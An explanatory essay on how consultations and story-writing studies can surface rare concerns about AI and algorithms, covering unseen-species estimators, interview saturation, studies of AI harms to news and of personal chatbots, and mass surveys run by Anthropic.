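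The estimate does not give the number of missing concerns, because 12 percent of mentions could be one fairly common concern or hundreds of very rare ones. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) describes a simple way to guess the total by dividing the number of types seen by one minus the Good–Turing estimate. Here that gives 12 ÷ 0.88, or between 13 and 14 concerns, so only one or two would be missing. The method works well if all the concerns are about equally common, but here some are clearly more common than others.

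Anne Chao's estimator allows for rare types. It squares the number of types seen once and divides by double the number seen twice, which here gives 6² ÷ (2 × 3) = 6 missing concerns. *Knowing when to stop* (2025), which uses the method to estimate the number of uncatalogued Gregorian chants, explains that the result is a minimum, so the true number of missing concerns could be much larger than six.

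All these estimates are unreliable when few people have answered. *An interpretable Good--Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) warns that the Good–Turing estimate varies a lot in small samples, so researchers who rely on it alone may stop too early. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, used an optimisation program to find estimators with about 80 percent of the Good–Turing estimator's mean squared error. This is a real improvement, but not enough to make estimates from a sample of ten reliable.

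The estimates also depend on how researchers group the answers. If a researcher decides that four of the six concerns raised only once are versions of more common ones, the Good–Turing estimate falls from 12 percent to 4 percent, even though the answers haven't changed. Barnett and Diakopoulos's 21 topics are an extreme case. None appeared only once, so the formula would put the chance of a new topic at zero, but only because the topic model and the merging had already removed the rare concerns. Organisers should apply the formula to the separate concerns before grouping them.

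### Saturation in interviews

Researchers who conduct interviews have a similar problem, and they often say they stopped at saturation, the point where further interviews add little or nothing new. In one well-known study, Guest and colleagues interviewed 60 sex workers in West Africa and identified 114 themes, 70 percent of which had appeared within six interviews and 92 percent within 12.

Such figures make small samples look better than they are. Guest and colleagues compared the first 12 interviews with what they found in all 60, not with everything the population could have told them. They acknowledge that any finished set of interviews will reach 100 percent by this measure. *Big Meaning* (2025) uses the term "pseudo-saturation" for a related effect, in which the most common points in a set of documents appear early even if later documents continue to add new ones.

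In *Open-ended interview questions and saturation*, Weller, Vickers and colleagues (2018) estimated what was missing from 28 sets of interviews they had collected (1,147 interviews in total), in which people listed all the fruits, holidays, industries or other things they could think of. They defined saturation as the point where the next person would add fewer than one new item. By this fairly loose standard, half of the sets needed 75 people or more, and the largest needed 194. In most sets, many of the items came from only one or two people.

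Weller and colleagues estimated the total number of items with capture–recapture, a method for counting hidden populations. For example, if one person names 15 illnesses, another names 31, and five are on both lists, the second person has named a third of the first person's illnesses. If the second person has also named a third of all illnesses, there must be 93. This simple version underestimates the total if both people tend to name the same well-known illnesses, so the researchers used versions that allow some items to be more popular than others.

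The set most like a consultation about risks came from 99 people who were asked to list "all the scary things you can think of". Death, heights and the dark were the most common answers. Each person listed 17 things on average, and together they named 453 different ones. The estimated number of things that people like them would find scary was at least 1,213, so the group had named at most 37 percent of them.

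Weller and colleagues then kept only the first three answers from each person. Ten people's full lists had contained 102 scary things, but their shortened lists contained only 18. The shortened lists reached saturation after an estimated 47 people instead of 177, because people tend to give the most obvious answers first. Short answers may also help explain why Barnett and Diakopoulos's topics levelled off so quickly, since each rater wrote a single brief explanation.

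It may help to ask each person for more answers, as well as asking more people. Weller and colleagues cite earlier research in which interviewers repeated people's answers back to them and asked for others, which produced about 50 percent more items.

Weller and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop trying to find everything and look for the most salient items, defined as those that at least 20 percent of people mention. With full lists, ten interviews found more than 95 percent of the salient items in nearly every set. This is sensible for studying what a community generally thinks, but it would exclude the long tail by definition.

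Braun and Clarke, in *To saturate or not to saturate*, question whether saturation is a useful idea in thematic analysis, where researchers develop themes by interpreting what people say. On this view, two researchers could reasonably find different numbers of themes in the same interviews, which is a good reason not to take an estimate like 1,213 too literally. But an organiser still has to decide when to stop asking, and a rough estimate of what is missing is better than simply declaring saturation.

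### People who are not in the sample

The formulas assume that organisers choose people at random from the population they care about. Guest and colleagues object that most interview researchers deliberately choose people likely to be informative. Paid online raters are not a random sample either. Mechanical Turk workers must be adults, for example, so no children rated the database's algorithm for testing pupils' literacy and maths.

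Choosing people deliberately can make rare concerns much easier to find. Van Rijnsoever (2017), in *(I Can’t Get No) Saturation*, simulated populations of 5,000 people or documents that held up to 101 different pieces of information. When the pieces were rare, with an average chance below 10 percent of appearing in any one source, a researcher sampling at random generally needed more than 1,000 sources to find them all. A researcher who used only sources that added something new needed about 46, and one who always picked the most informative remaining source needed about 20.

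Real organisers can't do quite this well, because they don't know in advance who has something new to say. The figure of 46 also leaves out the sources that the simulated researcher checked and rejected. But organisers often know which groups a technology will affect, and they can recruit a few people from each.

Adding more people to a panel does not bring in the concerns of a group that is missing from it. Suppose a government plans an algorithm that decides which care-home residents need a check during the night. Half of all residents would point out that they use the night check to ask for help to reach the toilet, and nobody else would think of this. An online panel with no residents would miss the problem whether it had 100 members or 100,000. The Good–Turing estimate would not reveal the gap, because it concerns only what more people of the same kind would say. A decline in new answers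 would not reveal it either, and such a decline also occurs when researchers run an AI agent repeatedly on a task like this.

If care-home residents make up 0.5 percent of the population, a random sample of the whole population would need 1,197 people to have a 95 percent chance of catching the problem. A sample of five randomly chosen care-home residents would have a 97 percent chance.

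## Stories about AI in the news by three groups of Europeans

In 2023, for *Anticipating Impacts* (journal version 2025), Kimon Kieslich, Nicholas Diakopoulos and Natali Helberger asked residents of the European Union to write stories about how generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video, could harm the news. They chose writers from three groups: news consumers, content creators (such as journalists and copywriters) and technology developers. The stories were longer than the brief explanations written by the online raters of government algorithms, who had not been chosen for their experience of what the algorithms did.

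### The writing task

Participants were asked to draw on their own experience and write a fictional scenario of about 300 words, set five years ahead in the country where they lived. It needed a setting, characters with motives and goals, and a plot whose events affected how people produce, distribute or consume news.

These requirements make writers supply details that a list of worries can leave out. A survey respondent can just answer "fake news", but a story needs someone who makes the fake and someone who suffers from it. In one story, a man called Adam recognises his own drawing in an image that somebody has processed without his permission. Five years is also near enough for writers to use the jobs and places they know.

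In a trial run, people had trouble imagining characters unlike themselves. The researchers therefore told news consumers to make their main character a news consumer, and gave the other two groups matching instructions.

Before writing, all participants read a short introduction to generative AI that listed three limitations: inaccurate output, missing or wrong sources, and bias. All three later appeared among the impacts in the stories, so these impacts can't be counted as discoveries, though participants might have thought of them anyway.

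Participants earned £11, plus £2 for a story in the best 10 percent. The researchers judged whether a story was creative, specific, believable and plausible. Rewarding creativity encourages unusual ideas, but rewarding believability and plausibility may discourage them, as the vetting of product scenes at Arizona State University could have done.

### From 156 stories to 119

The researchers recruited 52 people for each group through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In a small initial launch, a fixed fee had attracted too many people from poorer countries, so the researchers balanced each group across countries with low, medium and high average pay. Participants could write in their native language, and the researchers translated the stories by machine.

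They discarded 20 stories that had nothing to do with the news or generative AI, 12 of them by news consumers. They also worried that some participants had asked a chatbot to write for them. The survey form blocked pasting and required at least 1,000 characters, but anyone could still retype a chatbot's story. The researchers therefore looked for four warning signs:

- A detection program gave at least a 50 percent likelihood that AI had written the story.
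- The participant finished the story in under 20 minutes.
- The participant spent less than two minutes on the instructions.
- The story resembled those that ChatGPT produced when the researchers gave it the same task.

The researchers removed the 17 stories that had two or more of these signs of cheating. This left 119 stories, 35 by news consumers, 41 by content creators and 43 by technology developers. The checks were sensible but imperfect, since a person who both read and typed quickly would fail with no other sign of cheating.

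About 71 percent of the remaining writers had at least a bachelor's degree, and 89 percent were white. Kieslich and colleagues acknowledge that people from marginalised communities might have raised other concerns.

### Turning stories into a list of impacts

The researchers compared the stories using open and axial coding. In open coding, a reader gives each relevant passage a short label without using a fixed list. In axial coding, the reader groups related labels into broader themes. For example, one story describes Marcos, an ageing content creator whom nobody calls any more because he cannot compete with AI. A reader might label this "job loss" and then group it with "competition" and "loss of revenue" under "labour".

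Two of the researchers separately coded the same 30 stories and combined their labels into one scheme. Kieslich then coded the other 89, adding labels as new impacts came up, and the whole team revised the scheme over three long meetings. They ended up with 50 specific impacts in ten themes.

This method suits rare concerns better than the topic model that Barnett and Diakopoulos used on the crowd ratings, because a human reader can create a label for a single passage. But the labels still lose detail. In one story, a cybercriminal group with links to former journalists, news anchors and producers hacks a radio station. The list of impacts includes only "hacking" and "cybersecurity", so it omits the idea that the attackers could be people who used to work in the industry, which a media company might find useful.

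The researchers also don't report how many stories mentioned each impact. They describe some as frequent and others as seldom mentioned, and note that concern about media quality appeared in nearly every story. But readers can't tell which of the 50 impacts came from one or two people, or use the number of single mentions to estimate how many impacts are still missing.

### Impacts that only one group raised

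The table in *Anticipating Impacts* shows which groups raised each of the 50 impacts. All three groups raised nine of them, including job loss, fake news and polarisation. Two groups raised another 21, and only one group raised each of the remaining 20.

| | News consumers | Content creators | Technology developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 35 | 41 | 43 |
| Impacts raised | 33 | 26 | 30 |
| Impacts no other group raised | 11 | 4 | 5 |
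| Example | People tire of the news and turn away from it | Readers can't tell journalism from advertising | People lose control over AI |

Some of these differences fit the writers' jobs. Copywriters and marketing staff would probably notice a blurred line between articles and advertisements before other people did. More broadly, Kieslich and colleagues found that news consumers wrote more about well-being and trust, content creators about the quality of the media, and developers about security. They conclude that recruiting people with different roles and expertise is valuable.

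That advice is probably right, but groups of about 40 are too small to show that only one group has a particular concern. Even if people in every group were equally likely to write about an impact, it might appear in only one group by chance.

| Share of each group that would raise the impact | Chance that at least one group raises it | If any group raises it, chance that only one does |
|---|---|---|
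| 10% | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% |
| 5% | 99.8% | 5% |
| 2% | 91% | 37% |
| 1% | 70% | 64% |

In the study, 40 percent of the impacts each came from only one group, close to the figure in the 2 percent row. This doesn't prove that the groups think alike, because the real list mixes common and rare impacts. But luck could account for many of these 20 impacts, and it affects the rarest most.

Even a pattern that looks clear could be accidental. Suppose five of the 43 developers had written about hacking and none of the 35 news consumers had. If people in both groups were equally likely to write about hacking, all five would still be developers about 5 percent of the time. The researchers had 50 impacts to compare, so some patterns like this could appear by chance. With groups of this size, they could reliably detect only large differences, such as a theme that half of one group mentions and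 a tenth of another.

Some of the differences also depend on the labels. In the table, only developers raised "hacking" and only news consumers raised "cybersecurity", but these are nearly the same concern. The table lists "lack of regulation" for developers alone, although one of the quotations beside it, about legislation "severely lagging behind", comes from a content creator. Only news consumers' stories are labelled "copyright issues", yet content creators particularly emphasised copyright protection when the researchers asked about remedies.

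The instructions may also have contributed to the differences between the groups' stories. News consumers had to write about a news consumer, which may be why their stories dwelt on how the news makes its audience feel. Nationality may matter too. Some Polish participants connected AI with Russia's war against Ukraine, and Poles made up 29 percent of the content creators but 14 percent of the developers. Kieslich and colleagues say their sample is too small to compare countries systematically. Future researchers could separate the effect of the instructions from that of the writers' roles by asking some people in each group to write about another group's character.

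### What the stories added to experts' lists

Kieslich and colleagues compared their results with lists researchers had compiled from the literature on language models and image generators. They say those lists concentrate on society and consumers, whereas the stories also covered media workers' finances and moral choices. One character, Alejandro, has to decide whether to write an article with an unreliable AI tool or spend more time and effort on his own research. In the stories, harm occurred because some characters were malicious, some failed to foresee what the technology would do, and others knew the risks but feared for their jobs.

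The worry about jobs predated the stories. Kieslich and colleagues mention that earlier expert workshops, run by Irene Solaiman and others, had listed "labor and creativity". The stories' main contribution was probably the detail about why someone like Alejandro might use a tool he distrusts.

None of the 119 stories mentioned AI's environmental harm, which the experts had listed. By the rule of thumb for rare concerns, this suggests that fewer than about 2.5 percent of similar people would mention it if given the same instructions. But the instructions directed participants' attention to the news, and Kieslich and colleagues recommend using stories alongside experts' assessments.

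The study didn't ask any participants to list their concerns directly, so it can't show that writing a story brings out more concerns than a direct question would. It also can't show which concerns were justified, but the stories are set in 2028, so researchers could compare them with what happens that year.

### Would a label help?

After finishing their stories, participants considered a proposed European rule that would require anyone using generative AI to disclose it, for example with a label. They explained whether the rule would change what happened in their story. Kieslich and colleagues sorted the answers by how effective participants expected the rule to be.

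| Expected effect of the rule | News consumers | Content creators | Technology developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly effective | 39% | 34% | 44% |
| Partly effective | 27% | 18% | 18% |
| Not effective | 15% | 29% | 18% |

The other participants were unsure, expected the rule to have little or no effect, or thought it was irrelevant to their story. Supporters expected labels to help people recognise fake news. Sceptics thought that readers would ignore the labels or get used to them, as smokers do with warnings on cigarette packets, and that people who spread fake news on purpose would not comply.

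Eleven content creators expected no effect, compared with seven developers and five news consumers. Content creators look the most sceptical, but a difference between such small numbers could easily be due to chance. The reasons participants gave are more useful than the percentages, because they show how the rule might fail.

### Stories written by a language model

Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Simulating Policy Impacts*, tried to test the labelling rule on a larger set of stories, written by OpenAI's language model GPT-4. They first gave the model only the ten themes from the earlier study and asked for ten stories on each. The stories were repetitive. Nine of the ten on well-being were about mental harm and none were about physical harm. All ten on autonomy were about machines acting independently. At least 12 of the 50 impacts that the human writers had raised were missing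 from the model's stories on the same theme.

This is evidence that GPT-4 tended to return to the most obvious impacts, but Barnett and colleagues only checked its stories for impacts that were already on the human writers' list. Its stories on legal rights mostly discussed privacy, which is not on that list, so a possible addition counted as a failure. The model also dates from early 2024, and much more capable ones have appeared since.

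Barnett and colleagues then generated three stories for each of the 50 impacts, naming the impact in each request. They gave GPT-4 the text of the final European rule and told it to rewrite every story as if the rule were in force. Two of the researchers checked whether the stories showed the intended impact. They dropped 11 impacts, including discrimination and physical harm, because the model kept writing about something else. That left 117 pairs of stories about 39 impacts.

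On Prolific, 234 people in the United States each read three pairs, so six people rated each story. They scored it from 1 to 5 on how severe the harm was, how plausible the story was, how many people such harm could affect, and how specific the risk was to vulnerable people. Half the raters saw the original version first.

| Average rating | Original story | Story with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 3.66 | 3.27 |
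| Plausibility | 3.94 | 3.90 |
| Number of people affected | 3.79 | 3.56 |
| Specificity to vulnerable people | 3.06 | 2.93 |

The rule reduced the perceived severity of harms to legal rights, autonomy, labour, politics, well-being, trust and the quality of the media. It made no significant difference to harms involving education, security or social cohesion. The largest reduction was for legal rights, but copyright was the only impact left in that theme, so this result is based on three pairs of stories. Raters considered one impact, people tiring of the news, slightly more severe with labels than without, but the difference may be due to chance.

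Ratings like these, unlike a count of mentions, estimate how severe an impact would be and how many people it would affect, even if only one person thought of it. Organisers could use them to decide which rare concerns to investigate first.

The ratings are much weaker evidence about whether labels work, because GPT-4 decided what the labels did in each story. In one pair of stories, a reader called Mary is trapped in a stream of partisan articles. In the version with the rule, she notices that they are labelled "AI-generated", looks for opposing articles by human authors and makes up her own mind. Raters found this version much less severe. But many of the European sceptics doubted that readers would notice or care about labels, and the study cannot settle whether they would.

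GPT-4 could also misunderstand the rule. In another rewritten story, readers trust articles labelled "AI-generated" because they know that a human has reviewed them. But the rule exempts publishers from labelling a text if somebody has reviewed it and taken editorial responsibility, so a label would suggest that this hadn't happened. Barnett and colleagues recommend that policy experts check whether the effects in such stories are plausible. Rewriting alone might also make a story seem milder, so it would help to have GPT-4 rewrite some stories without any new rule.

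### How computing researchers use scenarios

Scenarios have quickly become more popular in computing research. *Scenarios in Computing Research*, the 2025 review, covers 59 papers published between January 2015 and January 2025 that used scenarios to explore the future of an emerging technology. There were about two a year from 2015 to 2020, then 11 in 2022, 14 in 2023 and 15 in 2024. AI was the main subject of 21 papers, all but one from 2022 or later.

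The reviewers, who include Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, sorted the papers by their main purpose.

| Purpose | Papers |
|---|---|
| Learn what stakeholders need and value | 22 |
| Help marginalised groups imagine technological futures | 12 |
| Provoke ethical reflection | 10 |
| Anticipate threats and risks | 10 |
| Explore how people perceive a new technology | 5 |

Only about one paper in six was mainly a search for harms, though the others may also have found some. The review covers one digital library and the proceedings of one other conference, so it leaves out much work in social science, law and future studies. The stories about AI in the news appeared in a journal outside its scope.

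The reviewers also assessed how much influence participants had. In 21 papers, the researchers only consulted them, for instance by asking them to rank or comment on options. Participants could change the researchers' options in 13 papers and helped to create the scenarios or other material in 17. They had authority over the process and its outcome in just five, one of which involved Indigenous communities in Namibia and Angola. The other three papers had no participants.

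Experts alone wrote the scenarios in 19 of the 21 papers that merely consulted people. Participants in these studies can still object to a scenario or point out what it omits, but if researchers only ask them to rank the options, they can't add an impact the experts overlooked.

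## Stories about personal chatbots by 106 Americans

After collecting the stories about AI in the news, Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024) studied personal chatbots such as ChatGPT, which have no fixed purpose. For *My Future with My Chatbot*, they gathered 106 stories by Americans about how these chatbots might affect users and society. They wanted to find the long tail of impacts as well as the most common ones.

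### A more open question

The task was much the same as before, with stories again set five years ahead. *Anticipating Impacts* had asked only for risks or negative impacts, but the chatbot writers could describe good impacts, bad ones or both. Kieslich and colleagues wanted to learn what people already associated with chatbots, and thought that asking only about harm would steer the answers.

Participants then explained, in at least 50 words, why the impacts in their story mattered to them and how those impacts related to their values. A story alone often doesn't show this. If a character stops seeing his friends after he gets a chatbot, a reader can't tell whether the writer minds the loneliness, the dependence on a machine or the power of the company that sells it. One participant explained that without human connection "the world starts to feel robotic and bland", a worry that would remain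 even if the chatbot worked perfectly.

The researchers recruited 135 people through Prolific and discarded 15 stories that weren't about personal chatbots. A detection program flagged 16 of the others as probably written by AI. This time the researchers contacted the writers, and 14 of them withdrew without disputing the result. Contacting them gave participants who had written their own stories a chance to object, though some may have found it easier to withdraw.

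As in the news study, some of what appeared in the stories was already in the instructions. The instructions included warnings that chatbots can be inaccurate or biased, misunderstand questions and process sensitive personal data. They also listed translation and scheduling as typical tasks. The stories featured wrong answers and privacy violations, as well as chatbots that organise people's days or translate to help cultures understand each other.

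### Good for users, bad for society

About half the stories dealt with everyday private life, 21 with business, 15 with creative work and nine with medicine. Kieslich and colleagues sorted the impacts by whether they were desirable and whom they affected.

| | Impact on individuals | Impact on society |
|---|---|---|
| Desirable | 47 stories (44%) | 5 stories (5%) |
| Undesirable | 40 stories (38%) | 26 stories (25%) |

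In all, 54 stories described an undesirable impact, so 12 must have been counted twice because they described harm to both individuals and society.

In the hopeful stories, characters gained confidence, lost weight, got through their work faster or had someone to talk to when they were depressed. In the gloomy ones, they became isolated or lost their jobs, creativity or ability to think critically. The harms to society included mass unemployment, misinformation and dependence on a few large technology companies. Only five writers imagined society as a whole benefiting. One of them had chatbots fight discrimination at work but didn't explain how.

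Kieslich and colleagues conclude that people will want chatbots for themselves, but that it is unclear who will deal with the harms to everyone else. They note that most participants worried less about faulty chatbots than about what happens when people rely on them. Rules that only make the product safer would not address the effects of that reliance.

The researchers also tested whether nine characteristics of the participants, such as age, income and race, predicted which kinds of impact they described. The only statistically significant result was that white participants were more likely to describe undesirable impacts (59 percent, against 44 percent of other participants). This surprised the researchers, because AI systems can discriminate against people of colour.

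This result may well be due to chance. The researchers ran one model for desirable impacts and one for undesirable impacts, which together gave 18 chances of a significant result. Even if none of the characteristics mattered, the chance of at least one significant result would be roughly 60 percent. Neither model as a whole predicted the stories significantly better than chance, and the researchers acknowledge that they had too few participants and call the results exploratory. Such models also can't help with rare impacts, because if only one person writes about religion, nobody can calculate what sort of people share that concern.

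### Religion, birth rates and ADHD

Three participants each described a harm to society that no one else mentioned. One feared that chatbots would lead people to abandon religion. Another expected the birth rate to fall because isolated users would have fewer children. A third thought that polarising chatbots would divide society further.

The long tail of impacts also includes benefits. One participant wrote that AI could help people who "struggle for other reasons such as ADHD", a disorder that makes it hard to concentrate and organise tasks. The remark appears to come from the participant's explanation of values, not from the story. If so, the participant was answering an ordinary question, although writing the story first may have helped them think of it.

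A single mention is very weak evidence of how common a concern is. Even if the 106 participants were a random sample of Americans, one mention would be compatible with anywhere from one in 4,000 to one in 20 Americans raising it.

Kieslich and colleagues also say very little about each of these impacts. They attribute the fall in the birth rate to isolation, but they don't say how chatbots would drive people away from religion. Believers might take moral questions to a chatbot instead of a priest, or replace the company of a congregation with online companions. A church would need to respond differently to each, so the story's plot matters more here than the label "religion".

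The researchers propose follow-up workshops with the people affected. Faith groups could discuss how chatbots might affect religious practice, and patients could describe uses that would help their own mental health. This approach is sensible because surveying a broad sample is a cheap way to find possible impacts, and people who know the subject can then judge whether and how those impacts could happen.

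The choice of groups needs care, however. A congregation consists of people who still attend, so a workshop on the abandonment of religion should also include people who have left. There is no obvious group to invite for a workshop on birth rates, and the researchers don't suggest one. Demographers would probably be more useful there than a workshop of chatbot users.

Workshops that follow up on the stories also can't recover concerns that nobody raised. The sample left out children, whom Prolific does not admit, as well as people who don't speak fluent English or lack the digital skills to take part in an online panel. More than half of the participants had at least a bachelor's degree. Kieslich and colleagues therefore recommend separate face-to-face workshops with vulnerable groups, which non-profit organisations could help to arrange.

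### A phrase from self-driving cars

When Kieslich and colleagues mention the long tail, they cite *The Anticipatory Paradigm*, a 2023 article by Adam Amos-Binks, Dustin Dannenhauer and Leilani Gilpin about AI systems that encounter unlikely events with large consequences. *Anticipatory Thinking Challenges in Open Worlds*, a related 2023 paper by the same three researchers, treats the "long-tail" of errors as an expression already in common use. There it refers to situations that are infrequent but have a high impact.

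Most of the examples Amos-Binks and colleagues give come from self-driving cars. Some cars have crashed because their vision systems mistook a concrete barrier for the horizon. Another car might stop on a motorway because it recognises the traffic lights on the back of a truck but not that they are cargo. Home insurers can calculate risk from long records of fires and floods, but nobody has a complete list of what a car may meet on the road. They suggest using AI to generate rare but realistic scenes, such as road signs lying on the ground, and testing the cars on them.

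Engineers care about the tail because rare events add up. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of strange situation, and a car meets each kind once in 100 million miles. It will meet one of them every 10,000 miles on average, which is about the distance many drivers cover in a year.

The phrase "long tail" means something different when researchers apply it to social impacts. A driving error is in the tail because it seldom happens, but an impact of chatbots is in the tail because few participants mention it. If chatbots did lower the birth rate, the change would affect a whole country and would not be a rare event. Engineers also include only errors with serious consequences, so readers who know the phrase from engineering may wrongly assume that every seldom-mentioned impact is important.

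Social impacts are also much harder to check. Engineers can restage the scene with the truck to see whether the car stops, but nobody can rerun a decade without chatbots to see whether more people would have kept their faith. People also disagree about whether losing it would be a harm.

### Would a plain question find as much?

Like the news study, the chatbot study had no comparison group that answered a direct question, such as what chatbots might do to users or society, so it can't show that people identify more impacts by writing stories than by answering a survey. Someone could easily give the answer "people will stop going to church" in a survey too.

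The closest thing to the missing comparison is a health technology experiment by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*. In it, 45 people filled in a form about the possible benefits and harms of an AI health product. One group did so straight away, another first read short AI-written stories about benefits and harms, and a third first explored such stories in a discussion with simulated experts.

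Without stories, 79 percent of the harms people named fell into three types: damage to health or well-being, loss of a service or benefit, and loss of privacy. Zhao and colleagues used Shannon entropy to measure how widely the answers were spread over 17 types of harm. Entropy is highest when every type comes up equally often. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an equivalent number of equally common types, which is easier to interpret.

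| Group | Entropy | Equivalent number of equally common types |
|---|---|---|
| No stories | 2.33 | 5.0 |
| Stories | 2.93 | 7.6 |
| Stories and discussion | 3.70 | 13.0 |

The differences are large and statistically significant, and the discussion seems to have added more than the stories did. Only the discussion group raised political harms, cultural harms and violence that technology makes easier.

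However, the participants read stories rather than writing them. The stories described harms, so readers may have repeated what they had just read. A group that read a plain list of the same harms would have shown whether the story form made a difference. The groups had only about 15 people each, mostly with technical backgrounds, and the two people who sorted the answers agreed only moderately. Entropy also measures how evenly answers are spread across known types, not whether they include a harm that nobody else has thought of.

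A much larger survey suggests that concrete situations help people think of risks. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, surveyed 960 Americans in August 2025. Participants first explained their opinion of generative AI's impact. Those who mentioned harm mostly named job losses, weaker creativity and critical thinking, or damage to the environment. Each participant then considered one of 24 situations involving a fictional chatbot called Waso. People thought of bodily injury when the situation was cooking for a friend with a nut allergy, and of wasted time and false beliefs when it was writing questions for a trivia night. Across all the situations, participants named a wider range of risks than in their general answers.

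This comparison is also imperfect, because the same people answered both parts in the same order, and the general question asked for an opinion rather than a list of risks. Having 24 different situations would alone produce some variety. But participants named similar risks whether or not the researchers told them what had gone wrong, so the setting seems to have prompted most of the ideas. This suggests that story writing has an advantage, since each of the 106 writers supplies a setting, while Li and colleagues had to come up with all 24 themselves.

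Environmental damage made up 11.6 percent of the answers to the general question, but Kieslich and colleagues report no chatbot story about it. Earlier surveys had not found it to be a key public concern, so people may have learned about it between the two studies. The stories may also have missed it because a plot follows its characters, and a character chatting at home doesn't see how much water a data centre uses.

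Researchers could settle the matter by randomly assigning people to write a story or answer direct questions. The direct questions could come from the survey in *Particip-AI* (2024), in which lay people choose a use of AI and describe its benefits, the harm if it failed or somebody misused it, and what would happen if nobody developed it.

Such an experiment should give both methods the same total time. The chatbot study took participants 45 minutes on average, while half of the participants in Li and colleagues' survey finished in about seven minutes. About 650 people could have answered that survey in the time that the 106 people spent on the chatbot study. If one person in 1,000 would raise a particular concern, a sample of 650 has a 48 percent chance of including someone who raises it, compared with 10 percent for a sample of 106. Stories would have to make each person about six times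 as likely to raise the concern to make up the difference.

### Vivid detail and likelihood

Stories might also make an impact seem more likely than it is. Under the conjunction rule of probability, two events can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) found that people often break this rule. A detailed description can seem more likely to them than a bare one because it better matches their idea of how things happen.

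*Conjunction Fallacy*, an online essay, recounts a 1982 experiment with forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates, even though every case it was considering also counted as a suspension of relations.

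Suppose a lonely man in Ohio spends his evenings with a chatbot, gives up dating and never has children, and maternity wards close across the state. Because this story combines many events, it can't be more probable than the plain statement that chatbots will lower the birth rate, but many readers would find it more convincing. Reducing stories to short labels loses useful detail, as it did with the news stories, but here it lets people judge how likely an impact is without the characters. People also make fewer of these mistakes when they think in frequencies, for example by estimating in how many of 100 similar countries the birth rate would fall.

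However, vivid stories don't always make an event seem more likely. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), a randomised experiment on climate change, people who read personalised letters felt worse about a future without climate action. The letters had no significant effect on how likely readers thought that future was, but made a future with climate action seem less likely.

Writing about a risk may make it feel closer than reading about it does. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with about 1,900 people in total. Some participants spent six or seven minutes writing about how cuts to science funding, or an attack on satellites, would affect their own lives, while an AI suggested how to continue. Others read an expert's story on the same subject. In both experiments, the risk felt closer to the writers than to the readers, by a little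 over a third of a standard deviation. Closeness here means that participants could imagine the effects and found them relevant to their lives. The experiments did not measure how likely participants thought the risk was.

Details sometimes made the stories less believable. Several participants doubted the 14-month wait for a specialist that the researchers had written into the funding scenario, and one called the satellite attack "a bit too doomsday to be believable".

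The participants' comments are some evidence that writing stories helps people find impacts. About a third of the positive comments on the satellite experiment were about dependence on satellites or vulnerability to losing them, often because of card and phone payments. One participant had not expected to depend on satellites but changed their mind while imagining an evening without them. However, the researchers chose the scenario, and the AI supplied many of the concrete details.

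Writing about oneself can also distract from the larger issue. Of the complaints about the funding experiment, 13 percent came from people who had concentrated on their own predicament and paid less attention to science funding as a policy. Something similar may partly explain why only five of the chatbot stories had benefits for society. A story needs characters, so it is easier to show a chatbot helping one person than helping a country.

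### Chatbots by late 2026

The chatbot stories are set in about 2029, so it is too early to say which of them were right. Some of their common hopes and fears already describe how people use chatbots. One participant in Li and colleagues' survey used them "as companions and for emotional support", as many of the writers had imagined, and credited AI with curing psychological problems. This account doesn't show that such use is good for people.

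OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. It gave the same figure for users whose conversations contained explicit signs of suicidal planning. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so each figure represents more than a million people. A random sample of 106 users would have about a 15 percent chance of including anyone from a group of that size. The estimates don't show that ChatGPT caused the attachment or the suicidal thoughts.

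In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denies responsibility. Kieslich and colleagues mention no story in which a chatbot encourages suicide, although in some stories chatbots comfort people with depression. So even the long tail of these stories seems to omit one of the gravest harms that people now attribute to chatbots. The sample included no teenagers under 18, and parents of teenagers might not have known about this danger.

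The evidence on religion is mixed. In 2024 a Catholic chapel in Lucerne put an AI Jesus in its confessional for two months, and many of the visitors who gave feedback described a spiritual experience. But people who had already given up on church were unlikely to visit. If religious belief or the birth rate falls sharply by 2029, it will be hard to tell how much chatbots contributed, because both had been declining in the United States for more than a decade before ChatGPT appeared.

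## Two mass consultations about AI that count answers

One story about chatbots emptying churches shows only that somebody thought of the possibility. Anyone who writes rules for a chatbot also needs to know how many other people would worry about it if they heard of it, and the simplest way to find out is to ask many people and count their answers.

In 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, let about 1,000 Americans propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the method and results. In December 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask about 81,000 Claude users what they hoped for and feared from AI. *What 81,000 people want from AI* (Anthropic, March 2026) presents their answers.

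### The case for counting

A count shows how widely people share a concern. In the interviews, 17 percent of Western Europeans worried about surveillance and privacy, compared with 7 percent of East Asians. Anthropic interviewed about 15,000 people in Western Europe and 10,000 in East Asia, so chance can't explain the ten-point gap. Chance could explain many of the differences between the small groups that wrote stories about AI in the news. A large sample can also show which groups see a problem first. Educators were 2.5 to 3 times as likely as the average interviewee to have seen AI weaken people's thinking, presumably that of their students.

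Counting also limits the influence of a few determined people. Suppose 20 campaigners each send 50 messages to an open consultation. Officials who look for striking concerns could end up reading mostly those 20 people's views. If the officials instead choose 1,000 people at random from the whole country and give each one vote, the campaigners will probably not be in the sample. This protection depends on the organisers choosing the participants, as they did for the chatbot vote but not for Anthropic's interviews, where participants chose themselves.

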